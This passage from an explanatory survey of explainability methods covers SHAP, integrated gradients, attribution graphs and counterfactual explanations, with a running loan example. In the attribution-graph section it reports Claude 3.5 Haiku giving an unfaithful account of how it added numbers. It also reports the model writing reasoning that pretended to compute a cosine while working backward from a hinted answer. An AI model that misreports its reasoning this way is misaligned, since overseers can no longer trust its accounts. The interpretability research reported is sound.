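A loan example adapted from *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) shows the difference. Suppose a model gives a score of 1 to applicants with steady income and 0 to everyone else, and ignores debt. Half of all applicants have steady income. Of those, 90% have low debt, while 90% of the others have high debt. For an applicant with steady income and low debt, the marginal version gives income 0.5 and debt 0. In the conditional version, learning that the applicant has low debt raises the expected score from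 0.5 to 0.9. Debt therefore adds 0.4 when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, so it gets the average, 0.2, and income gets the remaining 0.3.

Janzing and colleagues defended the marginal version in 2020. According to *Causal Shapley Values* (2020), they argued that the goal is to explain the prediction algorithm, and that setting one of its inputs does not change the others, even if the corresponding features are linked in the real world. With the marginal version, a feature that the model ignores always gets zero. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) goes further and rejects the conditional version for correlated features, arguing that it treats correlation as causation.

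On the other side, Frye and colleagues objected that the marginal version runs the model on impossible combinations of features, according to *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025). For instance, the model may score a 20-year-old with 30 years of employment. Its output for such people then affects the explanation, as with LIME's unrealistic samples. Conditional values avoid such cases and measure how much information each feature carries about the prediction.

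Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, connect this choice to a debate about indirect influence. A lender might remove ethnicity from its model but keep a postcode that closely tracks it. Marginal values would give ethnicity no credit, while conditional values could give it some because of its link to the postcode. An auditor looking for discrimination may want to see that link, but the credit would mislead a programmer looking for a bug, because the code never reads ethnicity. Kumar and colleagues find serious problems with both versions, since conditional values require another model of how the features depend on each other and marginal values rely on unrealistic inputs.

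According to *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, the most widely used SHAP software computes marginal values, even though the 2017 paper defined SHAP with conditional ones. A SHAP chart therefore may not account for correlations between inputs.

*Causal Shapley Values* proposes another option, which requires a diagram of what causes what in the real world. In the example above, debt would get 0.2 if low debt helped people get steady work, but nothing if steady work reduced debt or a third factor caused both. The quality of the explanation therefore depends on the diagram, which cannot be obtained from the prediction model.

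### Computing the values

An exact calculation requires the value of every coalition, and n features have 2ⁿ coalitions. Twenty features have about a million, and computing the value of each may require averaging over hundreds of baseline records. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that the problem is NP-hard in general, which means that no known algorithm is fast in every case. The calculation is easy for linear models with independent features, where each feature's share is its weight multiplied by the difference between its value and its average. For other models, averaging each feature's contribution over a random sample of the orders in which features join gives an estimate of its share.

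KernelSHAP uses regression instead. Lundberg and Lee showed that a weighted linear surrogate, like the one LIME fits, has the Shapley values as its coefficients if it has no complexity penalty and weights each coalition by

π(S) = (n − 1) / [C(n, |S|) · |S| · (n − |S|)]

where C(n, |S|) is the number of coalitions of that size. The weight is infinite for the empty coalition and for the full one, so the surrogate must match the model exactly at the baseline and at the case itself. With five features, a coalition of one or four gets a weight of 0.2, and a coalition of two or three gets about 0.067. LIME's kernel, in contrast, gives the least weight to samples with almost everything missing.

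In the loan model, the two exact matches fix the surrogate's constant at 0.2 and require its coefficients to add up to 0.7. The applicants with only one feature have equal weights. Coefficients of 0.3 and 0.1 would fit both of them perfectly but add up to only 0.4, so least squares raises each coefficient by 0.15. The result is

g = 0.2 + 0.45a + 0.25b

This surrogate is exact for the applicant with both features and the applicant with neither, but its scores for the other two are 0.15 too high. Its coefficients match those of the equally weighted LIME surrogate, but the two sets of coefficients generally differ when there are three or more features.

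KernelSHAP still has to sample coalitions when there are many features, but Lundberg and Lee found that it reached similar accuracy with fewer runs of the model than sampling feature orderings did.

TreeSHAP, which Lundberg and colleagues developed for decision trees and forests, avoids sampling. Linearity makes this possible because a tree's output is the sum of the contributions of its leaves, the end points that hold its predictions. Each leaf's contribution depends only on the features tested on the path to it. The loan model, written as a tree, has four leaves, and each coalition leads to a different leaf for the approved applicant and the neither-feature baseline.

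| Leaf's score | Coalition that reaches it | Income's share | Debt's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | empty | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| 0.5 | income | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 0.3 | debt | −0.15 | 0.15 |
| 0.9 | both | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Total | | 0.45 | 0.25 |

TreeSHAP's computation grows with the number and depth of the leaves, not with the number of coalitions. Its Shapley values are exact only for the value function it uses, so they still depend on how the software fills in missing features.

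None of these methods shows that 0.3 of the loan score comes from the two features together. Interactions matter even more when a language model reads text, because an answer may require one fact from each of two documents. Earlier methods for scoring interactions could handle only about 20 inputs. *SPEX* (2025) handles about 1,000 by assuming that only a few interactions matter.

SPEX uses a Fourier transform, which rewrites the model's output as a sum of terms, one for each possible group of inputs. If we code each loan feature as +1 when present and −1 when absent, the model becomes

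0.475 + 0.225a + 0.125b + 0.075ab

A thousand inputs would have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ terms, one for each subset of the inputs. If nearly all of them are close to zero, SPEX can find the large ones by running the model on relatively few altered inputs, using an algorithm borrowed from the decoding of noisy messages. On long inputs from three datasets, it reconstructed language models' outputs up to 20% more faithfully than methods that give one number per input. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several passages, the interactions it found agreed with human annotations. A successor, *ProxySPEX* (2025), needs fewer runs because it fits decision trees to the model's outputs and extracts the interactions from the trees. Both methods would miss much of a model's behavior if it depended on many small interactions.

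### Can the scores mislead?

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, argue that even exact Shapley values can rank irrelevant features above relevant ones. They use a definition from logic, in which a feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation. An abductive explanation is a set of features whose values guarantee the prediction, whatever the other features are, and from which no feature can be dropped without losing that guarantee. This amounts to an anchor with 100% precision over all possible inputs.

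Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an example with only two features.

| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

The case to explain is the top row. Its output is 1 because x₁ is 1, and x₂ makes no difference. But if the baseline is the average of all four rows (0.75), x₁ gets a score of 0 and x₂ gets 0.25. Adding x₁ first raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1, while adding it after x₂ lowers the expected output from 1.25 to 1, so the two effects cancel.

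In *Explainability is Not a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang give a similar example about a college that predicts how many extracurricular activities its students will take up. Every honors student gets a prediction of 1. But for one honors student from an urban household who studies science, the Shapley values are 0 for honors status, 0.083 for the household and −0.5 for the field of study. Changing only the predictions for arts students outside the honors program makes honors status rank first, although the student and the rule for honors students stay the same.

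They also checked every yes-or-no function of four yes-or-no features, except the two constant ones. More than 99% of these functions gave a nonzero score to an irrelevant feature for at least one input. None showed the complete reversal seen in the college example, where every relevant feature scores zero and every irrelevant feature has a nonzero score.

One reply is that relevance and Shapley values measure different things. An example is the decision, rather than the score, for the loan applicant with steady income and high debt, coded as 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. High debt alone guarantees refusal, so income is irrelevant in the logical sense. But with all four kinds of applicant as the baseline, income gets a Shapley value of 0.125 and debt gets −0.375. Income's positive value is reasonable because half of the applicants with steady income get loans, compared with a quarter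 of all applicants. The figure of 99% therefore includes many cases where the two definitions differ and neither is wrong.

This reply does not justify a score of zero for the only feature that determined the output. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) argues that the ranking of features by Shapley value does not match the sets of features that guarantee a prediction or the smallest changes that would alter it. Users who rely on the scores to identify either will sometimes be wrong.

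In the two-feature example, x₁'s average score is zero because its scores against different baselines cancel out. Against the row where both features are 0, x₁ gets 0.5 and x₂ gets 1. Against the row where only x₂ is 1, x₁ gets −0.5 and x₂ gets 0. Both features get 0 against the other two rows. Showing the spread of scores across baselines would reveal that x₁ has a large effect against two of the four, but SHAP users commonly see only the average.

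The scores also depend on which output we explain. If we explain whether the output equals 1, instead of its numerical value, x₁ gets 0.5 and x₂ gets 0, as they should. This is natural when the outputs are arbitrary class labels, but less suitable when they are real quantities. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, address the criticism that the earlier examples were artificial. Later examples include models whose output changes smoothly with the inputs, and in one of these the deciding feature scores 0 and the other scores 0.5.

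*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) and *The Explanation Game* (2025) trace the problem to the value function, not to Shapley's formula, and propose replacing that function. Under the new function, a coalition is worth 1 if fixing its features guarantees the prediction and 0 if not. In the two-feature example, x₁ gets 1 and x₂ gets 0. For the refused loan applicant, debt gets 1 and income gets 0, so the explanation identifies debt as the obstacle but no longer shows that income helped. *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (2025) describes another proposal, which scores each feature by how often it appears in abductive explanations.

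These corrections take a lot of computation. Deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-hard even for some very simple kinds of classifier, and *Shapley Revisited* (2025) points out that computing any score that is zero for every irrelevant feature must be at least as hard. The program nuSHAP avoids this difficulty for complex models by checking the guarantee only on a finite sample of inputs. A coalition may pass this check and still fail on an input outside the sample.

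Létoffé and colleagues compared nuSHAP with SHAP on 11 datasets, using the same samples for both. They scored the agreement between the two programs' top five features from 0 to 1, giving most of the weight to the highest ranks. They report essentially no correlation, but their averages vary widely, from 0 for images of handwritten digits to 0.84 for a small dataset of iris flowers. The two programs compute different quantities by design, so low agreement does not by itself show which ranking is more useful.

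## What do gradients and internal activations say about one prediction?

LIME and SHAP require running a model many times on altered inputs. Someone who has a neural network's parameters can get a similar list of numbers from one calculation, the gradient of the output with respect to the inputs. For an image, the gradient has an entry for every pixel. A saliency map displays these entries as a picture, with the brightest pixels showing where a small change would alter the output most.

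A gradient of the loan score only makes sense if the two features can vary smoothly. Suppose a and b can take any value from 0 to 1, so that a = 0.5 might mean an income that is steady for half the year. The rates of change are then

∂score/∂a = 0.3 + 0.3b

∂score/∂b = 0.1 + 0.3a

For the approved applicant, with a = 1 and b = 1, the gradient is 0.6 for income and 0.4 for low debt. These are the same two numbers LIME gave when its kernel was very narrow. The formula is a straight line in each feature while the other stays fixed, so the slope at the applicant's position equals the total change from "no" to "yes". In a curved model, the slope and the total change would differ. If the output were a², for example, the slope at a = 1 would be 2, but changing a from 1 to 0 would lower the output by only 1.

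Gradient entries measure how sensitive the score is to each feature and do not divide the score among the features. Practitioners often multiply each entry by the feature's value to get something closer to a contribution, as they would with the coefficients of a linear model. This can hide a feature that matters. For the refused applicant with steady income and high debt, the gradient is 0.3 for income and 0.4 for low debt, so reducing debt would help most. But this applicant has b = 0, so the product for debt is zero.

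### Where the output is flat

Gradients fail as explanations where the output has stopped responding to the inputs. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this problem, called saturation, with the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0. The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays there. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, even though x is the only input and accounts for the entire rise.

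The loan model would saturate if the lender capped its scores at 0.8. The approved applicant would then score 0.8, and a slightly less steady income would not change that score. Both gradient entries would be 0, even though income and low debt had together raised the score by 0.6. Gradients are even less useful for explaining the approve-or-refuse decision, because it changes only at the threshold.

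### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues' solution is to collect gradients all the way from a baseline to the case. Their method, integrated gradients, follows a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x. It averages each feature's gradient over the line and multiplies the average by the distance the feature moved:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here F is the model, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In practice, a program computes the gradient at 20 to 300 points on the line.

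On the line from the applicant with neither feature to the approved applicant, a and b both equal α. Income's gradient is 0.3 + 0.3α, which averages 0.45, and low debt's is 0.1 + 0.3α, which averages 0.25. These are also the Shapley values. Both features rise at the same rate along the line, so each gets half of the joint 0.3. Averaging over the two orders in which the features can be added also splits it equally. The two methods agree on any formula that is a sum of products in which no feature is multiplied by itself, as this one is.

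The capped model is not a formula of that kind, and on it the methods no longer agree.

| Method | Original model: income, low debt | Capped model: income, low debt |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the case | 0.6, 0.4 | 0, 0 |
| LIME, very narrow kernel | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.5, 0.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.45, 0.25 | 0.39, 0.21 |
| Shapley values | 0.45, 0.25 | 0.4, 0.2 |

The line reaches the cap about 90% of the way along, and the gradients beyond that point add nothing. LIME and the Shapley values use only the scores of the four original kinds of applicant, so they don't depend on where the line meets the cap.

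The gap can be much larger. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a model that outputs the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of (0, 0) and a case of (1, 3). Along the straight line between these points, x₁ is always the smaller input, so integrated gradients assign it the whole output of 1. Shapley values assign each input one half. The researchers call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

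Sundararajan, Taly and Yan defend integrated gradients with axioms because they could find no experiment that distinguished errors in the explanation from errors in the model. Several of the axioms match properties of the Shapley value. Completeness, the equivalent of Shapley efficiency, requires the attributions to add up to F(x) − F(x′). Two other axioms target rival methods for neural networks. Sensitivity requires a feature to receive a nonzero attribution if the input and baseline differ only in that feature and produce different outputs. Plain gradients violate this when the output saturates. Implementation invariance requires identical attributions for any two networks that compute the same function, even if their internal structures differ.

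These axioms hold for integration along any path on which every feature moves steadily towards its final value, not only the straight line. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable features alike. Shapley values also satisfy these conditions, but they do so by averaging over several paths. Sarpong and Commey call integrated gradients a canonical choice but not an assumption-free one, because each uniqueness proof restricts in advance which methods are considered.

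The baseline matters as much here as it does for Shapley values. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a neutral baseline for which the model's output is near zero, such as a black image. But the formula multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so with a black baseline every black pixel gets an attribution of zero, even if the model recognised the object by its dark parts.

### Noise, coarse maps and relevance

Saliency maps often look speckled because a network's gradient can change sharply between nearly identical images. SmoothGrad, which Smilkov and colleagues introduced in 2017, adds random noise to many copies of the input and averages their gradients. On the original loan formula, the average stays at 0.6 and 0.4 because the gradient changes at a constant rate. On the capped model, some noisy copies fall below the cap, so the averaged gradient is small but no longer zero. SmoothGrad also satisfies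 implementation invariance, according to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023).

Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues published the same year, uses activations from the last convolutional layer of an image network. These activations form many small grids, each recording where in the image some pattern appears. Grad-CAM weights each grid by the average gradient of the chosen label's score with respect to its cells, adds the weighted grids together, and sets negative totals to zero. Stretching the result to the size of the image gives a smooth heat map. The map can show that the label "dog" came from the left half of a photograph, but not which pixels mattered, because each grid has perhaps 14 by 14 cells.

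Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), introduced by Bach and colleagues in 2015, passes the output score backwards through the network. It divides each unit's share among the units that feed into it, in proportion to what each contributed, so the total stays roughly constant from layer to layer. Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP violates implementation invariance, which means that two networks with identical outputs can get different explanations. The chain rule makes gradients independent of a network's wiring, but it does not hold for the ratios of finite steps that LRP uses in place of gradients.

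The original LRP rules did not cover the operations that transformers, the networks behind language models, use to combine information from different words. Achtibat and colleagues added rules for these operations in 2024 with AttnLRP. For example, when two activations are multiplied, AttnLRP gives half of the product's relevance to each. This rule gives each feature 0.15 from the loan model's 0.3ab term, so the totals are again 0.45 and 0.25.

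### The dispute over attention

Some networks have attention layers. For each word it processes, an attention layer computes weights that add up to 1 and determine how much information the layer takes from every other word. Researchers began to highlight text according to these weights, assuming that heavily weighted words were the reasons for the output.

Jain and Wallace challenged this practice in 2019 in *Attention is not Explanation*. They found that attention weights in recurrent text classifiers often correlated poorly with gradients and with the effect of deleting words. They could also replace the weights with very different ones and get almost the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied later that year with *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that Jain and Wallace had constructed the replacement weights separately for each text, without showing that a trained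 model would ever produce them. When Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole models to use different weights, the alternatives were harder to find and guided a simpler classifier less well. They also found that some of the tasks barely needed attention, and concluded that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on what one means by the term.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that this exchange resembles older arguments about saliency maps. An attention weight shows where a layer took information from, but not what that information was or how later layers used it. Finding that out requires tracing the computation further.

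### Attribution graphs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) attempt this for language models in *Circuit Tracing*. Their method, developed at the AI company Anthropic, applies the idea of a local surrogate to the inside of the network. A transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information between tokens (words or pieces of words), and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each token separately. The units in the MLPs are hard to interpret because most respond to many unrelated things.

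Ameisen and colleagues train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the output of every MLP. It has millions of units, but a penalty during training keeps all but about a hundred from being active for any one token. A unit that is rarely active often responds to something recognisable, such as the word "digital" or a sum that ends in 5. Ameisen and colleagues call these units features, but "internal features" is clearer here because it distinguishes them from input features like income and debt.

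Substituting the transcoder for the MLPs produces a replacement model, which on its own only roughly imitates the original. For a small 18-layer model, the best version predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts, excluding easy cases where the original was more than 80% confident.

To explain one prediction, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local version for that prompt alone. They add an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from the MLP's and fix the attention weights at the values the original model computed. The local model then reproduces the original's output exactly. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that this holds only on that prompt, since the error terms differ for every input.

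An exact match achieved this way is weak evidence. The lender's simplified formula, 0.2 + 0.3a + 0.1b, matches the model exactly for the approved applicant if we add an error term of 0.3. But the error term doesn't explain the interaction, and keeping it for an applicant with income alone would give 0.8, while the model gives 0.5.

Fixing the attention weights has another purpose. Once they are constant, along with the factors that rescale activations between layers, the effect of one internal feature on another is linear. The effect of feature s on feature t is

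A(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activation of s and w(s→t) is the total strength of the direct connections between them. The input to each feature is the sum of these effects from earlier features, from the tokens of the prompt and from error terms. Drawn as arrows, they form an attribution graph that runs from the prompt to the predicted token.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program removes the parts with little influence on the output. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and reduces by 20% the share of the behavior that the graph explains. Researchers then label the remaining features by looking at texts that activate them, and group similar ones by hand.

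The graph describes the replacement model, so using it to explain the original model gives only hypotheses that need testing. Researchers can test them by changing internal features in the original model and checking whether the effects match the graph. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers "Austin", and the graph includes features for Texas as an intermediate step. When the researchers suppressed these features and activated ones for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". A saliency map could not have shown the Texas step, because it highlights only words in the prompt, such as "Dallas" and "capital".

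### A sum and the model's account of it

Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answers 95 when asked for 36 + 59. Asked how it got the answer, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The attribution graph for the answer instead shows two paths that combine to produce 95. One estimates the size of the sum, adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get roughly 92. The other uses only the last digits and a memorised table, in which 6 and 9 give a number ending in 5.

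Interventions largely support this description. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a first number ending in 6, the model answered 98, as if it had kept the estimated size and added 9 to 9. But when they suppressed the features for the final 9, it answered 91, where 6 + 6 would suggest 92. They caution against reading too much into the exact numbers.

The model's verbal account is therefore plausible but probably not faithful. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but developed its method of adding during training without any such guide. The model also gave its account after the answer, so the account cannot have helped to produce the answer.

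Good evidence shows that the two paths contribute to the answer. It is less certain that the model does nothing like carrying, because a graph with error terms can miss a mechanism. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) found that language models use largely separate circuits for each digit of a sum, and that changing one of these circuits did not pass a carry to the next digit. It concluded that a different mechanism probably handles carries.

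Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, looked for that mechanism in Olmo-3-7B, an open model, using sums of two to six digits. Simple classifiers could detect from the activations whether a column had a carry, but changing the activations did not reliably change the carry. The most successful intervention, designed to flip one carry, produced the expected answer for 12.5% of 64 pairs of sums. Copying activations from one sum to another never did. Dalton notes that no published addition circuit has been shown to change a digit and update the carry correctly, which leaves open whether the models rely on those circuits. The failures could also mean that the interventions targeted the wrong places. Either way, a network may not use the information that a researcher can decode from it.

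Reasoning that a model writes before it answers can affect the answer, because it becomes part of the model's input. Dalton found that earlier versions of Olmo also became more accurate when given the final version's written reasoning. Blocking the final version's access to the steps about carries changed its later predictions more than blocking random steps did.

Such reasoning can still misrepresent the model's computation. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 5 times the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot easily calculate, and told it that someone had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, as though it had calculated the value. The graph showed that it had instead divided the suggested answer by 5. When they suggested other answers, the model's written reasoning consistently arrived at those. On a similar problem with the square root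 of 64, the model found the correct root of 8 regardless of the hint.

### How much the graphs cover

Lindsey and colleagues report that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples come from those successful cases. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), it took a few hours of human work to understand the graph for a prompt of only tens of words.

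Two scores measure how much of a graph consists of internal features instead of error terms. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that researchers can trace back to the prompt without meeting an error term. The completeness score gives partial credit by measuring how much of the input to each important node comes from something other than error terms. On one example prompt, Ameisen and colleagues' graph had a replacement score of 0.61 and a completeness score of 0.80. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reports 0.617 and 0.902 for a newer transcoder over 100 prompts. It also reports 0.577 and 0.894 for an alternative with a separate transcoder for each layer, so the new design improved the scores modestly.

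The graphs work much less well on unusual prompts. When Ameisen and colleagues traced a model's refusal of a malware request written in scrambled letters, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled text were error terms, and the researchers could not find where the refusal began. The graphs also leave out inactive features, although a model may answer a question because something has switched off the features that would have made it decline.

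Fixing the attention weights left even more unexplained. For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed that the answer "B" came from the letter B in the prompt, but not why the model had attended to that letter. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) filled much of this gap by splitting each attention score into contributions from pairs of internal features, one at the attending position and one at the position attended to. The paper found that certain attention heads favoured option B because features for "correct answer" were active there. Moving those features to another option changed the answer. The extension uses a different kind of internal feature, and the effects that pass through the MLPs are no longer linear, so its graphs may apply even more narrowly to one prompt.

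Other groups have since taken up the method. Neuronpedia (2026), a site that hosts interpretability tools, released the OpenMOSS group's version, which also traces attention. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies attribution graphs to a model that reads images. Anthropic also experimented with attribution graphs in its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6.

A more basic problem is that the transcoder may reproduce an MLP's output by a different route. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by disturbing internal features in both the local replacement model and the original. One layer later, the effects were similar in direction (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is identical), but the differences grew substantially over further layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, identifies one cause. In a small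 logic network whose true workings were known, a transcoder produced the right output but replaced a computation of several steps with a sum of single steps. The penalty that keeps most features inactive encourages this, because a feature that is already active can contribute to many later layers while adding little to the penalty. The paper's evidence from real language models is preliminary, but cross-layer and per-layer transcoders sometimes implied sharply different mechanisms for the same behavior in those models too.

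## What would have had to be different for the decision to change?

Attributions and internal tracing describe how the model arrived at a score, but a refused applicant may care more about what would have got the loan approved. A counterfactual explanation is a changed input for which the decision would differ. For the applicant with steady income and high debt, the explanation is that the loan would have been approved if their debt had been low.

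In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed telling everyone who receives an automated decision, good or bad, what would have had to be different for the decision to change. A person can use this explanation without understanding the model, and a company can provide it without publishing its formula. Ideally, the explanation describes the smallest change that would alter the decision, with everything else held constant. This idea comes from philosophers such as David Lewis, who analysed "what if" statements by asking what holds in the closest possible world where the supposition is true.

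The applicant with neither feature would need both, because either one alone leaves the score below the threshold of 0.6.

### How a search finds the changed input

To find a counterfactual x′ for an input x, Wachter and colleagues solve

min over x′, max over λ: λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where f is the model, y′ is the desired score and d measures the distance between the two inputs. The first term penalises missing the desired score, the second penalises changing the input, and λ sets the balance between them. The search works much like training, except that it holds the parameters fixed and adjusts the input. The program follows the gradient until the total stops falling. If the score is still too far from y′, it raises λ and continues.

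Suppose debt can vary smoothly, the desired score is 0.6, and the distance is simply the change in b. For the applicant with steady income, the search gives these results:

| λ | Low debt (b) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 25 | 0.125 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 0.219 | 0.588 |
| 1,000 | 0.247 | 0.599 |

At λ = 10, the penalty for any change outweighs the gain in score. As λ grows, b approaches 0.25, where the score is exactly 0.6. But the real model accepts only 0 or 1 for this feature, so no applicant can have a value of 0.25. Wachter and colleagues handled such features by running the search once for each permitted value and keeping the closest solution. For this applicant, that leaves b = 1.

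A search may also settle on an input that is better than similar inputs but is not the closest one to the original that would change the decision. Running the search from several random starting inputs and keeping the best result reduces this risk. The other results can serve as alternative explanations.

The distance needs a common scale for features with different units. Wachter and colleagues suggest

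d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, the typical gap between a person's value and the median. A change of £5,000 then counts for less if incomes vary widely. The formula fails for a yes-or-no feature when more than half of people share one value, because the MAD is then zero.

Measuring distance as the sum of absolute changes also tends to produce sparse counterfactuals, which change only a few features. Suppose a score must rise by 0.1, and one unit of the first feature adds 0.1 while one unit of the second adds 0.05. The smallest total change is to raise only the first feature, by one unit. Minimising the sum of squared changes would instead raise the first by 0.8 and the second by 0.4, because squaring makes one large change count for more than two moderate ones.

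Wachter and colleagues showed that the choice of distance measure can greatly change the counterfactual. They used a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from race, previous grade average and entrance exam score, and looked for changes to these inputs that would have given each student an average prediction. With plain squared distance, the counterfactual for a student with a grade average of 2.7 had an impossible grade average of 8.4. After they adjusted for how widely each feature varied, the counterfactual had a grade average of 2.9 and a much higher exam score.

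For the Black students in their examples, the counterfactuals changed race to white, which showed that the predictions depended on race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant, just as knowing that an applicant would have got the loan with low debt does not show that income was irrelevant.

### Changes a person could make

The nearest input that changes a decision may be useless as advice. With image classifiers, searching for that input produces adversarial perturbations, which are changes that alter the label but are too small for people to notice. Wachter and colleagues say this happens because the altered images lie slightly outside the space of real images, and conclude that a counterfactual must be possible as well as close. Later methods therefore penalise inputs unlike the training data. People correcting misclassified images also made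 larger and more meaningful changes than algorithms did, according to a 2023 study by Delaney and colleagues cited in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025).

A counterfactual also needs to be actionable. One in which the applicant is ten years younger may be realistic, but nobody can act on it. Ustun, Spangher and Liu addressed this for linear models in 2019 by searching only over changes that a person could make. Their method can also establish that no permitted change would alter the decision.

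Often several counterfactuals are equally close. If the lender lowered its threshold to 0.3, the applicant with neither feature could win a loan through steady income or through low debt. Each is a single change, and the better choice depends on the applicant's circumstances. DiCE, which Mothilal, Sharma and Tan introduced in 2020, therefore searches for a whole set at once and rewards the set for being diverse. The reward is the determinant of a matrix with entries

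Kᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + distance between counterfactuals i and j)

For two counterfactuals the determinant is 1 − K₁₂². It is 0 if they are identical and 8/9 if they are two units apart.

All these methods treat features as if each could be changed independently, but changing one often changes another. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera argued in 2021 that advice should recommend actions and use a causal model to predict their consequences, an approach called causal recourse. Suppose that a steady income would eventually allow the applicant with neither feature to pay off their debts. The counterfactual still lists two changes, but the applicant needs to take only one action, finding steady work. Improving one feature can also make another worse. Someone who sells a car to clear a debt may lose the job they drove to.

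As with causal Shapley values, someone has to supply the causal model. Karimi and colleagues proved in 2020 that nobody can guarantee recourse without knowing the true causal equations. Lenders rarely know them.

### When the advice fails

A counterfactual describes the current model, so it may no longer hold after the lender retrains. The closest counterfactuals are the most fragile, because they barely cross the threshold. In the smooth version of the loan model, the applicant with steady income reaches the threshold of 0.6 at b = 0.25. If retraining lowered the formula's constant from 0.2 to 0.19, the same applicant would score 0.59 and the lender would refuse. Reducing debt further, to b = 0.5, would leave a margin of 0.1. In 2021, Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju proposed a method that seeks changes that still work under the worst model shift within a chosen range. Applicants must usually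 change more to meet this standard.

Applicants can also follow the advice without becoming more likely to repay. Suppose the lender's records include 100 people with steady income and low debt, of whom 90 repaid. Another 400 people with steady income and high debt then move their debts into relatives' names, receive loans, and repay at their old rate of 50%. The records now show 290 repayments from 500 borrowers who appear to have steady income and low debt. After retraining, the score for this group is 0.58, so the lender refuses all of them, including people who really have low debt. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup proposed in 2023 to recommend only actions that would improve the real outcome, here the chance of repaying, which also requires causal knowledge.

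Someone who builds a model can also exploit the search for counterfactuals. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed in 2021 that a tiny change to an input can lead the search to a very different counterfactual. Their models, trained on lending and crime data, looked fair to an auditor, but adding a slight, fixed alteration to some groups' records made the changes those groups needed for a favorable decision up to 20 times smaller.

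### Can language models write their own?

A language model can propose a counterfactual for its own answer without any search. Researchers test the counterfactual by giving the model the edited input in a new conversation and checking whether the answer changes.

In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested seven models, including OpenAI's o3, on small datasets about incomes, house prices and heart disease. Each dataset contained every combination of values for two to four features, so they could locate the true nearest counterfactual by running a model on every case.

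When researchers asked language models for a counterfactual about income without requiring the smallest change, an average of 97% of each model's edits changed its answer. But the edits were often much larger than necessary. Asked how a house would have to differ to be worth over $1.5 million, o3 chose the largest and best-equipped house in the dataset 46% of the time. When the prompt asked for the smallest sufficient change, only 36% of the income edits worked. Across all three datasets, the models found a nearest counterfactual 15% of the time.

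In a separate test, o3 picked the nearest of four candidates in all 1,000 trials, so trouble with measuring distance does not explain these failures. Mayne and colleagues found no explicit attempt by another model, DeepSeek-R1 70B, to predict its own answer in 30 of its reasoning traces. The model often wrote as though some other model were making the decision.

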